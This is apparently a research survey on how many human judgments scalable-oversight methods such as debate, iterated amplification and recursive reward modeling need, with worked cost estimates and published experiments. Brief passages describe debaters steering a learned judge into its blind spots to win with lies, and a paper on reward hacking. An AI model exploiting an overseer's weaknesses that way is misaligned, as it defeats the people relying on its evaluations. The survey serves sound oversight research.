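Debate needs a second system as capable as the first, and training has to give both the right incentives. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies what a judge can verify with only one system, the prover, and shows that this can work if the result doesn't depend on a few human answers.

A task is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result. The prover lists every question it would have asked people, along with the answers it predicts. It then commits to the list with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can reveal single entries later but can't change them. It also proves that its conclusion follows from the listed answers. The judge picks entries at random and asks people those questions, which takes on the order of 1/ε human judgments.

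With 66 supporting papers out of 99, the prover can be wrong about any 16 without changing the majority. If it is wrong about 17 or more, 25 random checks will find at least one of the errors with 99% probability. People have to do all 25 checks, because there is no opponent to point out a mistake. With 50 supporting papers, one error can reverse the result, so people have to check nearly every paper. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every task that depends on a black box.

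This guarantee assumes that the prover has realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues give another version that holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. In that version, the number of human judgments also grows with the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

One human judgment is enough if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which is a fairly simple type of formula. Two different formulas of this type agree at very few points, so comparing the prover's answers with the true ones at one random point almost always reveals a lie. A database can be encoded this way, but it is hard to see how the method would work with people, because a random point on the formula usually doesn't correspond to any question a person could answer.

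### Which queries reach people?

Li and colleagues count queries to human judgment, but they say the count measures the debaters' computation. It can measure either one, depending on who answers at the end of each run.

In the protocol as written, every run that reaches the bottom of the tree ends by comparing Alice's last claim with human judgment. If a person makes every comparison, 293 runs require 293 human judgments, or about 15 hours at three minutes each. The queries Alice makes while preparing her subclaims are again only predictions.

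The proof of the lower bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker and adds their queries together. Bob's predictions therefore count toward the 58 questions, so people don't have to answer all 58. Doubly-efficient debate still needs only one human judgment here, though the debaters have to work through all 970,299 pieces.

A small change that Li and colleagues don't discuss would also reduce the human judgments in their protocol to one. Bob could predict the human answer at the end of every run and ask for a real judgment only once, on a claim he expects a person to reject. If Alice is lying and Bob predicts well, he will almost certainly find such a claim in the 293 runs. If she is honest, the person will confirm whichever claim he picks, and she wins. The debaters still do all 293 runs, but the human time falls from 15 hours to three minutes.

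If Bob can't predict which claims a person would reject, people have to judge more of the runs themselves. Prover-estimator debate can also require many human judgments, because training takes on the order of ρ^d debates, and each can end with a human judgment unless a learned judge is used instead.

Of the three cases, only disagreement among people directly increases the number of human judgments needed, because the judge has to poll real people to find out how many would say yes. Hidden flaws and sensitive arguments mainly add work for the debaters. They require more human judgments only if people, instead of models, judge the end of each repeated debate.

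## How many human calls does iterated amplification make per decomposition tree?

In the iterated amplification method that Christiano and colleagues published, a person handles one question and the subquestions directly beneath it, which takes the same number of human calls however deep the decomposition tree is. A human predictor then makes most of those calls in the person's place. If a developer instead put a person at every question, people would have to work through the whole tree, because iterated amplification has no debaters to choose which branch a judge sees.

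### A person at every question

Suppose the report on quantitative easing has ten chapters, each chapter rests on ten claims, and each claim rests on ten sources. One person decides whether the report is sound, ten people check the chapters, 100 check the claims and 1,000 check the sources. For branching factor b and depth D, the number of people is

**1 + b + b² + … + b^D = (b^(D+1) − 1) / (b − 1)**

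With b = 10 and D = 3, this gives 1,111. One more level of splitting raises it to 11,111.

The tree needs about twice as many human calls as it has questions, because people have to pose the questions as well as answer them. They answer all 1,111 questions and pose the 1,110 below the top one, which makes 2,221 human calls for one training signal, the answer to the top question.

Some writers use a larger unit. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research nonprofit Ought, defines a call as a task that a worker has 15 minutes to solve. By that definition, the tree takes 1,111 calls, or about 278 hours of work.

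Ought (2020) also tried a small version with real people. Experts read movie reviews by Roger Ebert and made one clearly true or clearly false claim about each review. They supported it with subclaims and short quotes, and other experts added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges together found any step unlikely to be valid, the claim counted as false.

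The 49 arguments with two levels averaged only 4.2 steps, but Ought collected 1,552 judgments on them, or about 32 per argument and 7.5 per step. Several people judged each step so that occasional mistakes would cancel out. But the judges disagreed widely, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. The method classified 69% of the claims correctly with the settings that worked best in hindsight, and did little better than chance with others. At 7.5 judgments per step, the tree for the report on quantitative easing would take more than 8,000 judgments.

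*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of iterated amplification as a massive tree of people consulting each other. If every question splits in two and the tree has depth 99, the formula gives about 10^30 people. But if distillation were perfect, a model could imitate this tree after about 99 rounds of training, because each round adds a level. The number of rounds therefore grows linearly with depth, even though the number of people grows exponentially. Distillation is imperfect in practice, and Hubinger notes that a model would reach the limit exactly only with unlimited data, size and training time.

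### One level at a time

In the published method, a transcript with k subquestions takes k + 1 human calls. The tree's depth doesn't affect this count because the model answers each subquestion directly instead of splitting it further. It can do this because it has already trained on easier questions, whose targets came from their own subquestions. Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model doesn't have to follow the tree.

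One of their test problems shows how much this saves. The task is to find where a certain card ends up after a fixed reshuffle of 64 cards is repeated 63 times. The program that stands in for the person requests the card's position after 31 reshuffles, then requests where a card in that position goes after another 31, and then looks up the effect of one more. Including the final answer, it makes four calls.

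To work through the whole tree, the program would also have to split each question about 31 reshuffles, and then the questions about 15, 7 and 3. Splitting all 31 questions in the tree, at four calls each, takes 124 calls. In amplification, the model learns about 31 reshuffles before it can learn about 63, so the target answer for 63 takes only four calls.

To judge the report on quantitative easing, the economist would ask the model about each of the ten chapters and then write an overall answer. This takes 11 human calls instead of 2,221. Christiano and colleagues expect that developers will often use the process to score the model's answers instead of to write answers for it to copy. That would also take 11 calls, because the economist would still ask ten subquestions and then give a score in the last call.

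The model can't help with chapters unless it has also trained on questions about claims and sources. People make 34 calls to produce one transcript at each of the three levels they split, plus one direct answer about a source. Developers would need many transcripts at every level, but they could use the trained model on other reports as well. Another level of splitting would add 11 calls to these 34, and 20,000 to the 2,221 in a tree where people answer every question. The claim that amplification needs many human calls per tree is therefore true of that all-human tree, but only loosely true of the published method.

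### Handing the calls to a human predictor

Even 11 calls per training signal would be too many for a run with millions of signals. Christiano and colleagues therefore run four processes at the same time:

1. A person answers some questions with the model's help, and the developer records every decision.
2. The human predictor trains on these decisions.
3. The predictor and the model answer a much larger number of questions together.
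4. The model trains on those answers.

Only the first process takes human time, and it supplies the M human judgments in the cost formula.

The table shows how often they queried the hand-written program that played the person's part in each of their 2018 experiments.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 reshuffles? | Do half the reshuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
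| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | Find the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that this point belongs to? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
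| Wildcard search | What do all entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Ten million alone is about 400 to 1,700 times the number of queries in the table. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the predictor and the model first had to produce each answer.

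The predictor needs so much less data because it never learns to solve the task. In wildcard search, it learns to fill in a blank and add two numbers, while the model has to learn to add as many as 64 entries at once. Christiano and colleagues expect the same gap in realistic tasks, since splitting a question with a helper available can't be harder than answering it without one.

Realistic tasks would still need more human calls, partly because imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models, which could reduce the number of calls, but an experiment with a hand-written program can't show by how much. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also can't show whether people can split interesting questions.

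The toy tasks were also unusually easy to imitate because each used one or a few rules to split questions at every level. An economist would split "Is this report sound?" very differently from "Does this study support this sentence?", so the predictor would need examples of both. M probably depends more on how many kinds of questions people have to split than on how many questions are in the tree.

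The subanswers the predictor receives also change a lot during training. At first the model answers at random. The person can answer simple questions without help but has to give up on others. In the experiments, the program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Later, when most subanswers are right, the person mainly has to combine them. A predictor trained only on early transcripts would be bad at this, so developers have to keep collecting new transcripts.

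Hubinger mentions a version in which the model takes the person's place, either a fixed share of the time or more often when it is confident. If the model makes 90% of the calls, a transcript with 11 calls needs a person for 1.1 of them on average. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which models handle the subtasks they are confident about and people handle the rest. This saves human time only to the extent that the model's confidence is justified, because no person sees the subtasks it is confidently wrong about.

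### What depth still costs

A deeper tree makes training harder, though it doesn't make a transcript longer. The model has to learn each level before it can help with the next. In the card problem, it first learns the effect of two or three reshuffles, which the program can work out from single lookups. It can then help with four to seven, and so on up to 63. Until the model has learned the lower levels, a transcript about 63 reshuffles still uses four calls but probably produces a useless target.

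Errors also accumulate from one level to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always less accurate than the process it was imitating. That process was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several subanswers to all be correct.

A simple calculation shows how bad this could get. Assume every question splits in two, both subanswers have to be right, and the model gets 1% of answers wrong at each level even when its targets are correct. It is then right 99% of the time at the bottom, 97% one level up, 86% three levels up and 53% five levels up. The general formula is

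**accuracy = 0.99^(number of questions in the tree)**

Because the model answers the 1,111 questions instead of people, it has to be very accurate. For the top answer to be right 90% of the time, the model could make a mistake on only about one question in 10,000. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that one wrong subanswer makes the whole report wrong. If a conclusion rests on 66 of 99 papers, the economist can still reach the right answer with several wrong subanswers. In the experiments, the accuracy lost at each level was small enough for amplification to learn all five tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning did.

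Combining subanswers can go wrong even if each one is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that depend on each other. Suppose all ten chapters of the report assume that bond traders didn't expect the purchases. The economist asks about each chapter and is told each time that its conclusion is probably right. Counting these answers as independent evidence would make the report look much more reliable than it is, since an error in that one assumption would undermine every chapter. The paper also points out that some subquestions will still be hard enough for experts to disagree about. The economist could therefore make all 11 calls as planned and still produce a bad training target.

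Christiano and colleagues explain that the training questions have to include everything people might ask as a subquestion, not only the questions the developer cares about. For the card problem, they gave equal weight to five ranges: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 reshuffles. If they had made every number from 2 to 63 equally likely, about half the questions would have involved 32 or more reshuffles, and only 3% would have involved two or three, even though all the other questions depend on those.

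The developer can list an algorithm's subquestions in advance, but has to guess an economist's or collect them from transcripts and add them to the training set. A subquestion can also leave out information needed to answer it. For example, if the economist asks whether "the estimate in table 7" is reliable, the subquestion must also include what the report uses the estimate for.

Some questions will never come up in training, and one of them may contain an error. If the developer trains on 100 of the 1,111 questions, chosen at random, any particular question has a 91% chance of being left out. In forum discussions of the two schemes, people have used this as an argument for debate, because a debater who knows about the error can steer the debate toward it.

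This argument is strongest for rare errors. If the model misreads every table with two header rows, it will probably do so on some question in the training set, and the economist can correct it there. A single misquoted study is easier to miss. But an opponent helps only if it can find the error, and with an obfuscated argument it may have no better method than random sampling.

### Choosing between 1,000 vacations

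Irving and colleagues use a vacation example to show why a shallow debate can do more than a shallow amplification tree. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can reliably say which of any two is better. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Alice's only safe choice is the best destination, so a debate with two statements and one verdict is enough to find it.

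A person using amplification could ask the model for the best destination in the first half of a list of 1,000, ask for the best in the second half, and compare the two. That takes three human calls. The model has to answer the same question about lists of 500, 250, 125 and so on, which takes about ten levels of splitting because 2^10 is 1,024. If people did all the work in the tree, they would make 999 comparisons, since each comparison rules out one destination.

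Splitting the list into ten parts reduces the depth to three, but the person then makes 11 calls per transcript and must compare ten destinations at once. Collecting one transcript at each level takes 30 human calls with two-part splits and 33 with ten-part splits, so wider splits reduce the number of training rounds but not the number of human calls.

In debate, Bob searches all 1,000 destinations for one that beats Alaska, such as Bali, and the judge doesn't need to know that Bali was an option. Amplification instead relies on a person, or a model that imitates one, to come up with the subquestions. Irving and colleagues expect this to be a serious limit when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick the ones that matter.

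They also describe a way to remove the difference. They divide amplification into three parts: an Answerer that gives answers, a Questioner that poses subquestions, and a Checker that combines the results. Normally the Questioner learns to imitate a person. A developer could instead reward it for subquestions that help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. If the Answerer's output is Alaska, a Questioner trained this way could pose the subquestion of whether Bali would be better, and the Checker would have to compare only those two.

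The developer then no longer needs people to pose subquestions. If a person plays the Checker, each training signal takes one human judgment, as in debate. The Questioner is in effect the second debater. Ordinary amplification requires a person to be able to ask the question that exposes a lie, while debate and the modified version only require a person to recognize a lie once it has been pointed out.

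Debate and amplification still differ in the kind of feedback they give. If Alice loses a debate after making five statements, the verdict doesn't show which one was the mistake, so the developer needs many debates to see the pattern. In amplification, a transcript with five subquestions gives the predictor six examples to imitate and the model one target answer. Six human calls may therefore be more informative than one verdict, particularly early in training, though neither Irving and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues measured this.

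Developers can mix the two kinds of feedback. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest training debaters partly on statements written by people. Conversely, in Ought's experiment with movie reviews, people judged each step of a debate-like argument with rebuttals separately, instead of judging the whole exchange.

### Newer systems that train on their own trees

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on tasks that the models themselves split into subtasks. The systems closest to amplification use programs or other models, not people, to judge the subtasks.

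In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to work at every point in a tree of subtasks. The model decides when to hand part of its task to a copy of itself, which can do the same. In a crafting game modeled on Minecraft, they allowed up to six levels of delegation during training. In tests, the model used up to ten levels and solved much harder tasks than it had trained on.

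Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they run the whole tree and give every copy its own reward:

**reward = own success + λ × share of its direct subtasks that succeeded**

With λ = 0.4, a copy that succeeds while half of its subtasks fail gets 1.2. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero in the crafting game, where a program could check every subtask. For questions about very long documents, they set it to 0.4, and another language model judged whether each subtask had succeeded. If people had to make these judgments, a tree with 1,111 tasks would again need 1,111 human judgments, 1,000 of them at the bottom level. To stop the lower levels from dominating training, Gandhi and colleagues give every level the same total weight.

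Judging every subtask is a lot of work, even for a model. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work. Before their model hands over a subtask, it writes a short list of weighted success criteria, which it later uses to score the result. To teach it to write useful lists, they run the same subtask several times, have a program or a judge model check which attempts succeeded, and reward lists that rank the successes above the failures. They use outside judgments of subtasks only for this training.

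The method beat other recursive systems by an average of 5.4 points on one set of tasks and 13.1 on another, and the model's own scores worked better as a reward than using the judge directly. But without the training, the model's criteria helped little and inconsistently. As with a human predictor, a developer can stop collecting a judgment at every point in the tree but still needs enough outside judgments to train the replacement.

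Other projects use models instead of people to pose subquestions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions that guide another model's reasoning. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that models often recover from a bad first split, but that the first split still affects their overall performance. A developer who can make only a few human calls might therefore benefit most from using them at the top of the tree.

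Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had models generate easier and easier versions of a calculus problem and train on those first. A small model went from solving 1% of undergraduate-level integration problems to 82%. The training needed no human feedback because a computer can check an integral.

*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), from the company Deep Cogito, describes training language models by "iterated distillation and amplification", the name of Christiano's method, but its amplification step makes no human calls. The model instead gets more computing time, for example to reason at length, check its answers or try several times. It then learns to give the improved answers directly.

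Christiano and colleagues included a person because their method has no outside measure of a good answer. The way that person splits questions and combines answers, including the value judgments involved, defines what the model should aim for. To compare two transit systems, someone has to decide how much construction disruption is acceptable in return for shorter journeys later. A crafting game needs no such judgment because the player either makes the item or doesn't. The newer systems show that models can learn to work through deep trees without human calls when a program can check the final result, but they don't show how many human calls a task like the report on quantitative easing would need.

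## What does recursive reward modeling cost when people label a real tree?

In recursive reward modeling, people label the work of every agent, including the agents that only help with judging. This takes more labels than training one agent, but far fewer than having people check every piece of a decomposition tree. The best-documented case is from 2021, when OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole novels.

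### Labels add across levels

In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user judges the first agent unaided, and each trained agent then helps judge the next. Each helper has a narrower task than the agent it helps judge. For example, if the last agent writes fantasy novels, the user can't read a whole novel for every label, so helpers summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose.

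Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate them and gives instructions to the chief executive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents safer, instead describes it as a hierarchy in which higher-level models supervise the reward models below them. A planner who took this to mean that people give labels only at the top would leave the labels for training the helpers out of the budget.

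For the report on quantitative easing, a developer could train three agents. One checks whether a source supports a claim, one assesses chapters, and one writes reports. If each agent needs 10,000 labels, the total is

**labels = levels × labels per level = 3 × 10,000 = 30,000**

The labels add up in this way because the developer trains each helper once and then reuses it. Suppose judging a report takes ten chapter assessments, and each of those takes ten source checks. If people did all the work themselves, each report label would take 111 human judgments, which is also the number of questions in an amplification tree of this shape, and 10,000 labels would take 1.11 million. A fourth level would add 10,000 labels if the developer reused the helpers, or 10 million judgments if people did everything.

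The number of labels depends on the number of agents, which can be larger than the number of levels. If the novel writer has four separate helpers, the five agents need 50,000 labels. If each helper needs four helpers of its own, there are 21 agents and 210,000 labels. Leike and colleagues allow the agents to share parameters or even be copies of one model, which could reduce the number of labels, but the shared model would still need examples of each kind of task.

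They also expect human feedback to become "increasingly leveraged" at higher levels, because the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. In the example, the user does all the work of judging a source check, one of the 11 steps in judging a chapter assessment, and one of the 111 steps in judging a report. The label on the report is still a single human judgment, so J is 1, as in debate.

Leike and colleagues don't estimate how many labels each level needs or settle whether developers could afford them. Agents that already understand ideas such as fairness and cooperation might need fewer labels, but searching for flaws in the reward model and labeling each one would add to the total.

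### How OpenAI split up a novel

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The team, which included Leike and Christiano, describes the method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It also counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people judge the higher-level ones.

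A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins several summaries for the model to summarize, and this repeats until one summary is left. Each summarizing task is a node in the tree, and its height is the number of levels between it and the passages.

| Height | What the model summarizes | Tasks per book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) | About 200 |
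| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from height 2 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues give the average number of tasks at the two lowest levels and say that most trees reach height 3. The three tasks at height 2 follow from joining up to eight summaries at a time. The total is about 224 tasks per book.

To collect a label, the team picked one task and had the model write all the summaries below it. A labeler then either wrote a summary (a demonstration) or chose the better of two model summaries (a comparison). The model learned to imitate the demonstrations, and the comparisons trained a reward model that scored the model's summaries during reinforcement learning. A program split the tasks, so nobody had to pose subquestions, and each label took one human judgment instead of the k + 1 human calls in an amplification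 transcript.

The team collected about 100,000 labels. The first labels covered only the opening passages of each book, because tasks higher in the tree are of little use until the model can write plausible summaries of passages. The team then added the height-1 task directly above those passages, and finally the rest of the tree.

### Labeling the whole tree would save nothing

Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4 minutes, including the reading. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, and sharing the reading time among them reduced the average to about 2 minutes per comparison.

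Without splitting the task, a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarize it, or about 13 hours per demonstration.

Making one comparison at every node would take slightly longer than that:

**224 nodes × 4 minutes = 896 minutes, or about 15 hours**

Judging all 200 passages requires reading the whole book, which takes more than eight of the 15 hours. Writing a summary at every node would take about 24 hours.

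Even these totals are probably too low, because they use the times for passages, and the text at height 1 can be two to three times as long. Wu and colleagues report that a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, as did a set of three comparisons. At that rate, one demonstration or one set of comparisons at every node would take 37 to 56 hours.

So splitting the task saves human time when people label one node and then move on, often to a different book, but not when they label every piece. Wu and colleagues put the difference at more than 50 times, which fits the slower timings, since 13 hours is 52 times as long as 15 minutes. It is 195 times as long as a four-minute comparison. They estimate that the human time behind their 100,000 labels would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 books. At four minutes per label, it would have been enough for only about 500.

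A label on one node is also less informative than a judgment based on the whole book, because labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. At the top of the tree, that text was a few of the model's own summaries, so a labeler could approve a final summary that was wrong about the book.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers go back to the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' task harder. In the scheme Leike and colleagues proposed, the user does judge the actual outcome, with help, so a label would probably take longer than these timings suggest.

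The team still needed people to read whole books to find out whether the method worked. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. At 13 hours per reader per book, that is 1,040 hours before any rating. This time counts toward A, the later human checks, in the cost formula.

### Comparisons or demonstrations?

According to Hubinger, an advantage of recursive reward modeling is that people only have to give feedback, while amplification by imitation needs demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using a smaller model and only the task of summarizing passages.

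A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. Using the team's estimate of 2.3 minutes per comparison when comparisons are made in threes, the mixed labels took about 730 hours and the demonstrations about 1,080. When the team doubled both sets of labels, the model trained on mixed labels was clearly better, and its labels took about 700 fewer hours.

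Although a comparison provides less than one bit of information and a written summary can contain thousands, the comparisons improved the model more per hour of human time once it had learned the basics from demonstrations. The number of bits a person reads or writes is therefore a poor measure of how much a label helps training. The experiment doesn't show that comparisons alone would have been enough, because every model in it started with demonstrations.

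### Most of the tree needed no labels

The team also trained a model on only the first subtree of each book, which is one height-1 task and the 10 to 13 passages below it, or about 6% of the tree. It summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. On BookSum, a separate set of book summaries, it scored slightly higher than they did on measures of word overlap and slightly lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

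By the formula above, this tree would need labels at four levels, but labels at two were enough because the tasks at every level were so similar. A model that can summarize 12 short summaries has learned most of what it needs to summarize eight longer ones. Wu and colleagues found that a single model worked better than separate models for the two lowest levels, so they trained one model for all levels.

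The report on quantitative easing would probably need labels at more levels, because its tasks differ much more from one level to the next.

Labels at the bottom of the tree helped higher up in another way. Extra training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, because the model had better text to work from.

Training on the full tree was disappointing. The last large model the team trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it, even though it had more labels. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

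- They had done little tuning of the largest models' training settings because of the computing cost.
- The summaries that labelers had to work from were worse higher up the tree, and labelers agreed with each other less when those summaries were less coherent.
- Only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning were passages, although passages make up almost 90% of the tree.

The last model was worse at every height, including on passages, so the team thought the mix of tasks was unlikely to be the cause. They had no good explanation for why more labels would make a model worse, and they couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. The result is weak evidence that labels near the top do harm, but the study doesn't show that those labels were worth collecting either.

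### Do errors accumulate?

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next agent. They hope training can dampen these errors, for example by using several helpers or teaching agents to look for errors. If the errors stay within bounds, each agent gives grounds to trust the next, as in a proof by induction.

In the book project, errors accumulated. Labelers rated the summaries of whole books lower than those from any single step. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries received 6 out of 7 points, and on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people.

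Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. A character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage containing the request and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would see the proposal in the summary and have no reason to doubt it.

Information can also disappear without anyone making a mistake. If a novel hints at growing resentment in dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary would miss a main theme.

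Letting people check the original would help only if they noticed when they needed to. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. With the AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. In recursive reward modeling, the errors people miss go into the labels for the next agent, and a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see just the improvement.

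In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice until the helper's assistance no longer made them more accurate.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 university graduates hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English and tested several levels of help. At the first level, people saw two AI answers before choosing their own. The second level added two AI critiques of those answers, and the third added two critiques of those critiques.

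In mathematics, people chose the right answer 44% of the time without help. With help from the larger of two AI models, their accuracy rose to 69% at the first level and 70% at the second, then fell to 66% at the third. Across both subjects and both models, the third level lowered accuracy in three of four cases and raised it by about eight points in the other. If each test had 64 questions, as in the team's earlier experiments, the drops were only one to three questions and could easily be chance. Even so, the third level didn't reliably help. Time per question mostly stayed the same or fell as people received more help.

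In the earlier experiments, people wrote the answers and critiques themselves. A third-level judgment required six earlier pieces of work, two at each level below it. Wen and colleagues count these and the judgment itself as seven units of effort, compared with five at the second level and three at the first. The effort grows by only two units per level because both critics at each level review the same pair of answers or critiques. If each critic needed a separate pair, the third level would take 15 units.

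Both the number of labels and the risk of oversight failure limit depth. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models a chain in which each AI system, once a trusted system has overseen it, oversees a stronger one, and finds the number of levels most likely to succeed. More levels make each step in ability smaller and easier to oversee, but every level is another place where oversight can fail.

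### What people have labeled since

Later projects have mostly used people to design trees or to check automated judges, instead of labeling nodes for training.

*CNNSum* (2024) comes closest to the version Wu and colleagues had wanted to try. Its 23 annotators combined AI-written chapter synopses into summaries of Chinese novels. When two synopses conflicted, they asked a model to find the relevant part of the novel and corrected the mistake by hand. However, the project used the summaries to test models, not as rewards.

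Judging finished book summaries is still expensive. In *FABLES* (2024), checking the claims in five AI summaries of a book took annotators about 10 hours and cost $200 to $250. That is about two hours per summary, not counting time spent reading the book. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) also built its summaries level by level, but had people check the results for only one book because checking more would have cost too much.

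*PaperBench* shows how much expert work it can take to label every bottom node of a tree. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. For each paper, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric, a tree of requirements that they kept splitting until an expert could check each bottom requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 bottom requirements, or about 416 per paper. Only these need a human judgment, because a program computes the higher scores as weighted averages.

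At the full 15 minutes per judgment, grading one attempt at one paper would take 104 hours. In practice it took tens of hours. Experts therefore graded attempts at only five papers, and the team used those grades to test a model that grades the rest for about $66 per attempt.

People still had to write the rubrics, and each took several weeks with help from one of the paper's authors. That time doesn't grow with the number of training signals. If a rubric takes 120 hours to write, that is 12 hours per attempt when it scores ten attempts and about seven minutes when it scores 1,000. For a single report on quantitative easing, writing a rubric this detailed would take longer than having the economist read the report. It would make sense only if the developer had many reports on the same question to score.

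*RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, uses people in a similar way. A panel of nine, including a senior physician, reviewed about 4,000 real user questions and defined every node of the tree. A mostly separate panel of six then measured how well the resulting scores agreed with experts.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) applies this division of work to training. A model scores attempts with a rubric for each task, and people rank only some of the attempts to check the scores. The rubric scores matched people's rankings better than scores from a model given the same general instructions for every task, but they still differed from people's rankings on several tasks.

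A fixed rubric can miss an aspect of a task, and Leike and colleagues warn that the agent may then do anything at all with that aspect. They suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what is missing. Lyu and colleagues automate part of this by rewarding their model for subtasks that together cover more of the original task. The reward requires a verified list of what the task includes, so for a report on quantitative easing, someone would first have to write that list.

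## Can a learned judge replace most human verdicts?

In experiments, learned judges already give nearly all the verdicts in debate training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a judge on 1,611 human judgments, then used it to score about 20,000 debates. Later experiments used no human verdicts. It is harder to keep the judge accurate while the debaters learn to persuade it.

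### Why the judge could be weaker than the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed leaving most debates to a learned judge. They argue that the judge can learn from less data because it doesn't have to be as smart as the debaters. In a debate about the report on quantitative easing, one debater may have to search 100 pages to find a miscopied figure, but the judge only has to compare that figure with its source.

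A learned judge can replace most human verdicts only if the debate ends in something easy to check. If it ends in a disagreement about whether a statistical method suits the data, the judge needs much of the debaters' expertise. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty, which arises when the judge has to decide whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. An answer can be correct even if the reasoning contains a mistake, so a judge that has seen a real mistake may still have to solve the problem.

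People's verdicts could also be too unstable to learn from. If every new statement changes a person's mind, the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Irving and colleagues suggest testing for this by asking people their opinion at several points in the debate.

A bigger concern is that the judge has to be right about the debates that the debaters steer it into, not about an average debate. In an early example, the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge learned from randomly chosen pixels, and its errors on such pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits. When debaters chose the pixels, most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, a weakness that the judge's average accuracy didn't reveal. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules didn't let the honest debater reveal blank pixels.

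Irving and colleagues propose comparing the learned judge's verdicts with people's, but this also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If people pick the right side in 90% of debates and the judge agrees with them in 90%, the judge could be right in anywhere from 80% to 100% of debates.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read in full. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Each gave two speeches, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

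The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team trained on human judgments from two earlier experiments, 851 of them on debates and 760 on *consultancies*, in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer. About 10% of these judgments may have been wrong. Without the training, GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the correct answer only half the time.

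The team then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against itself. In each of two rounds of training, it debated 1,252 questions twice. Each debate branched into four transcripts because one side wrote two versions of every speech. The judge therefore had about 20,000 transcripts to score (N in the cost formula), or about 12 for each of the 1,611 human judgments (M).

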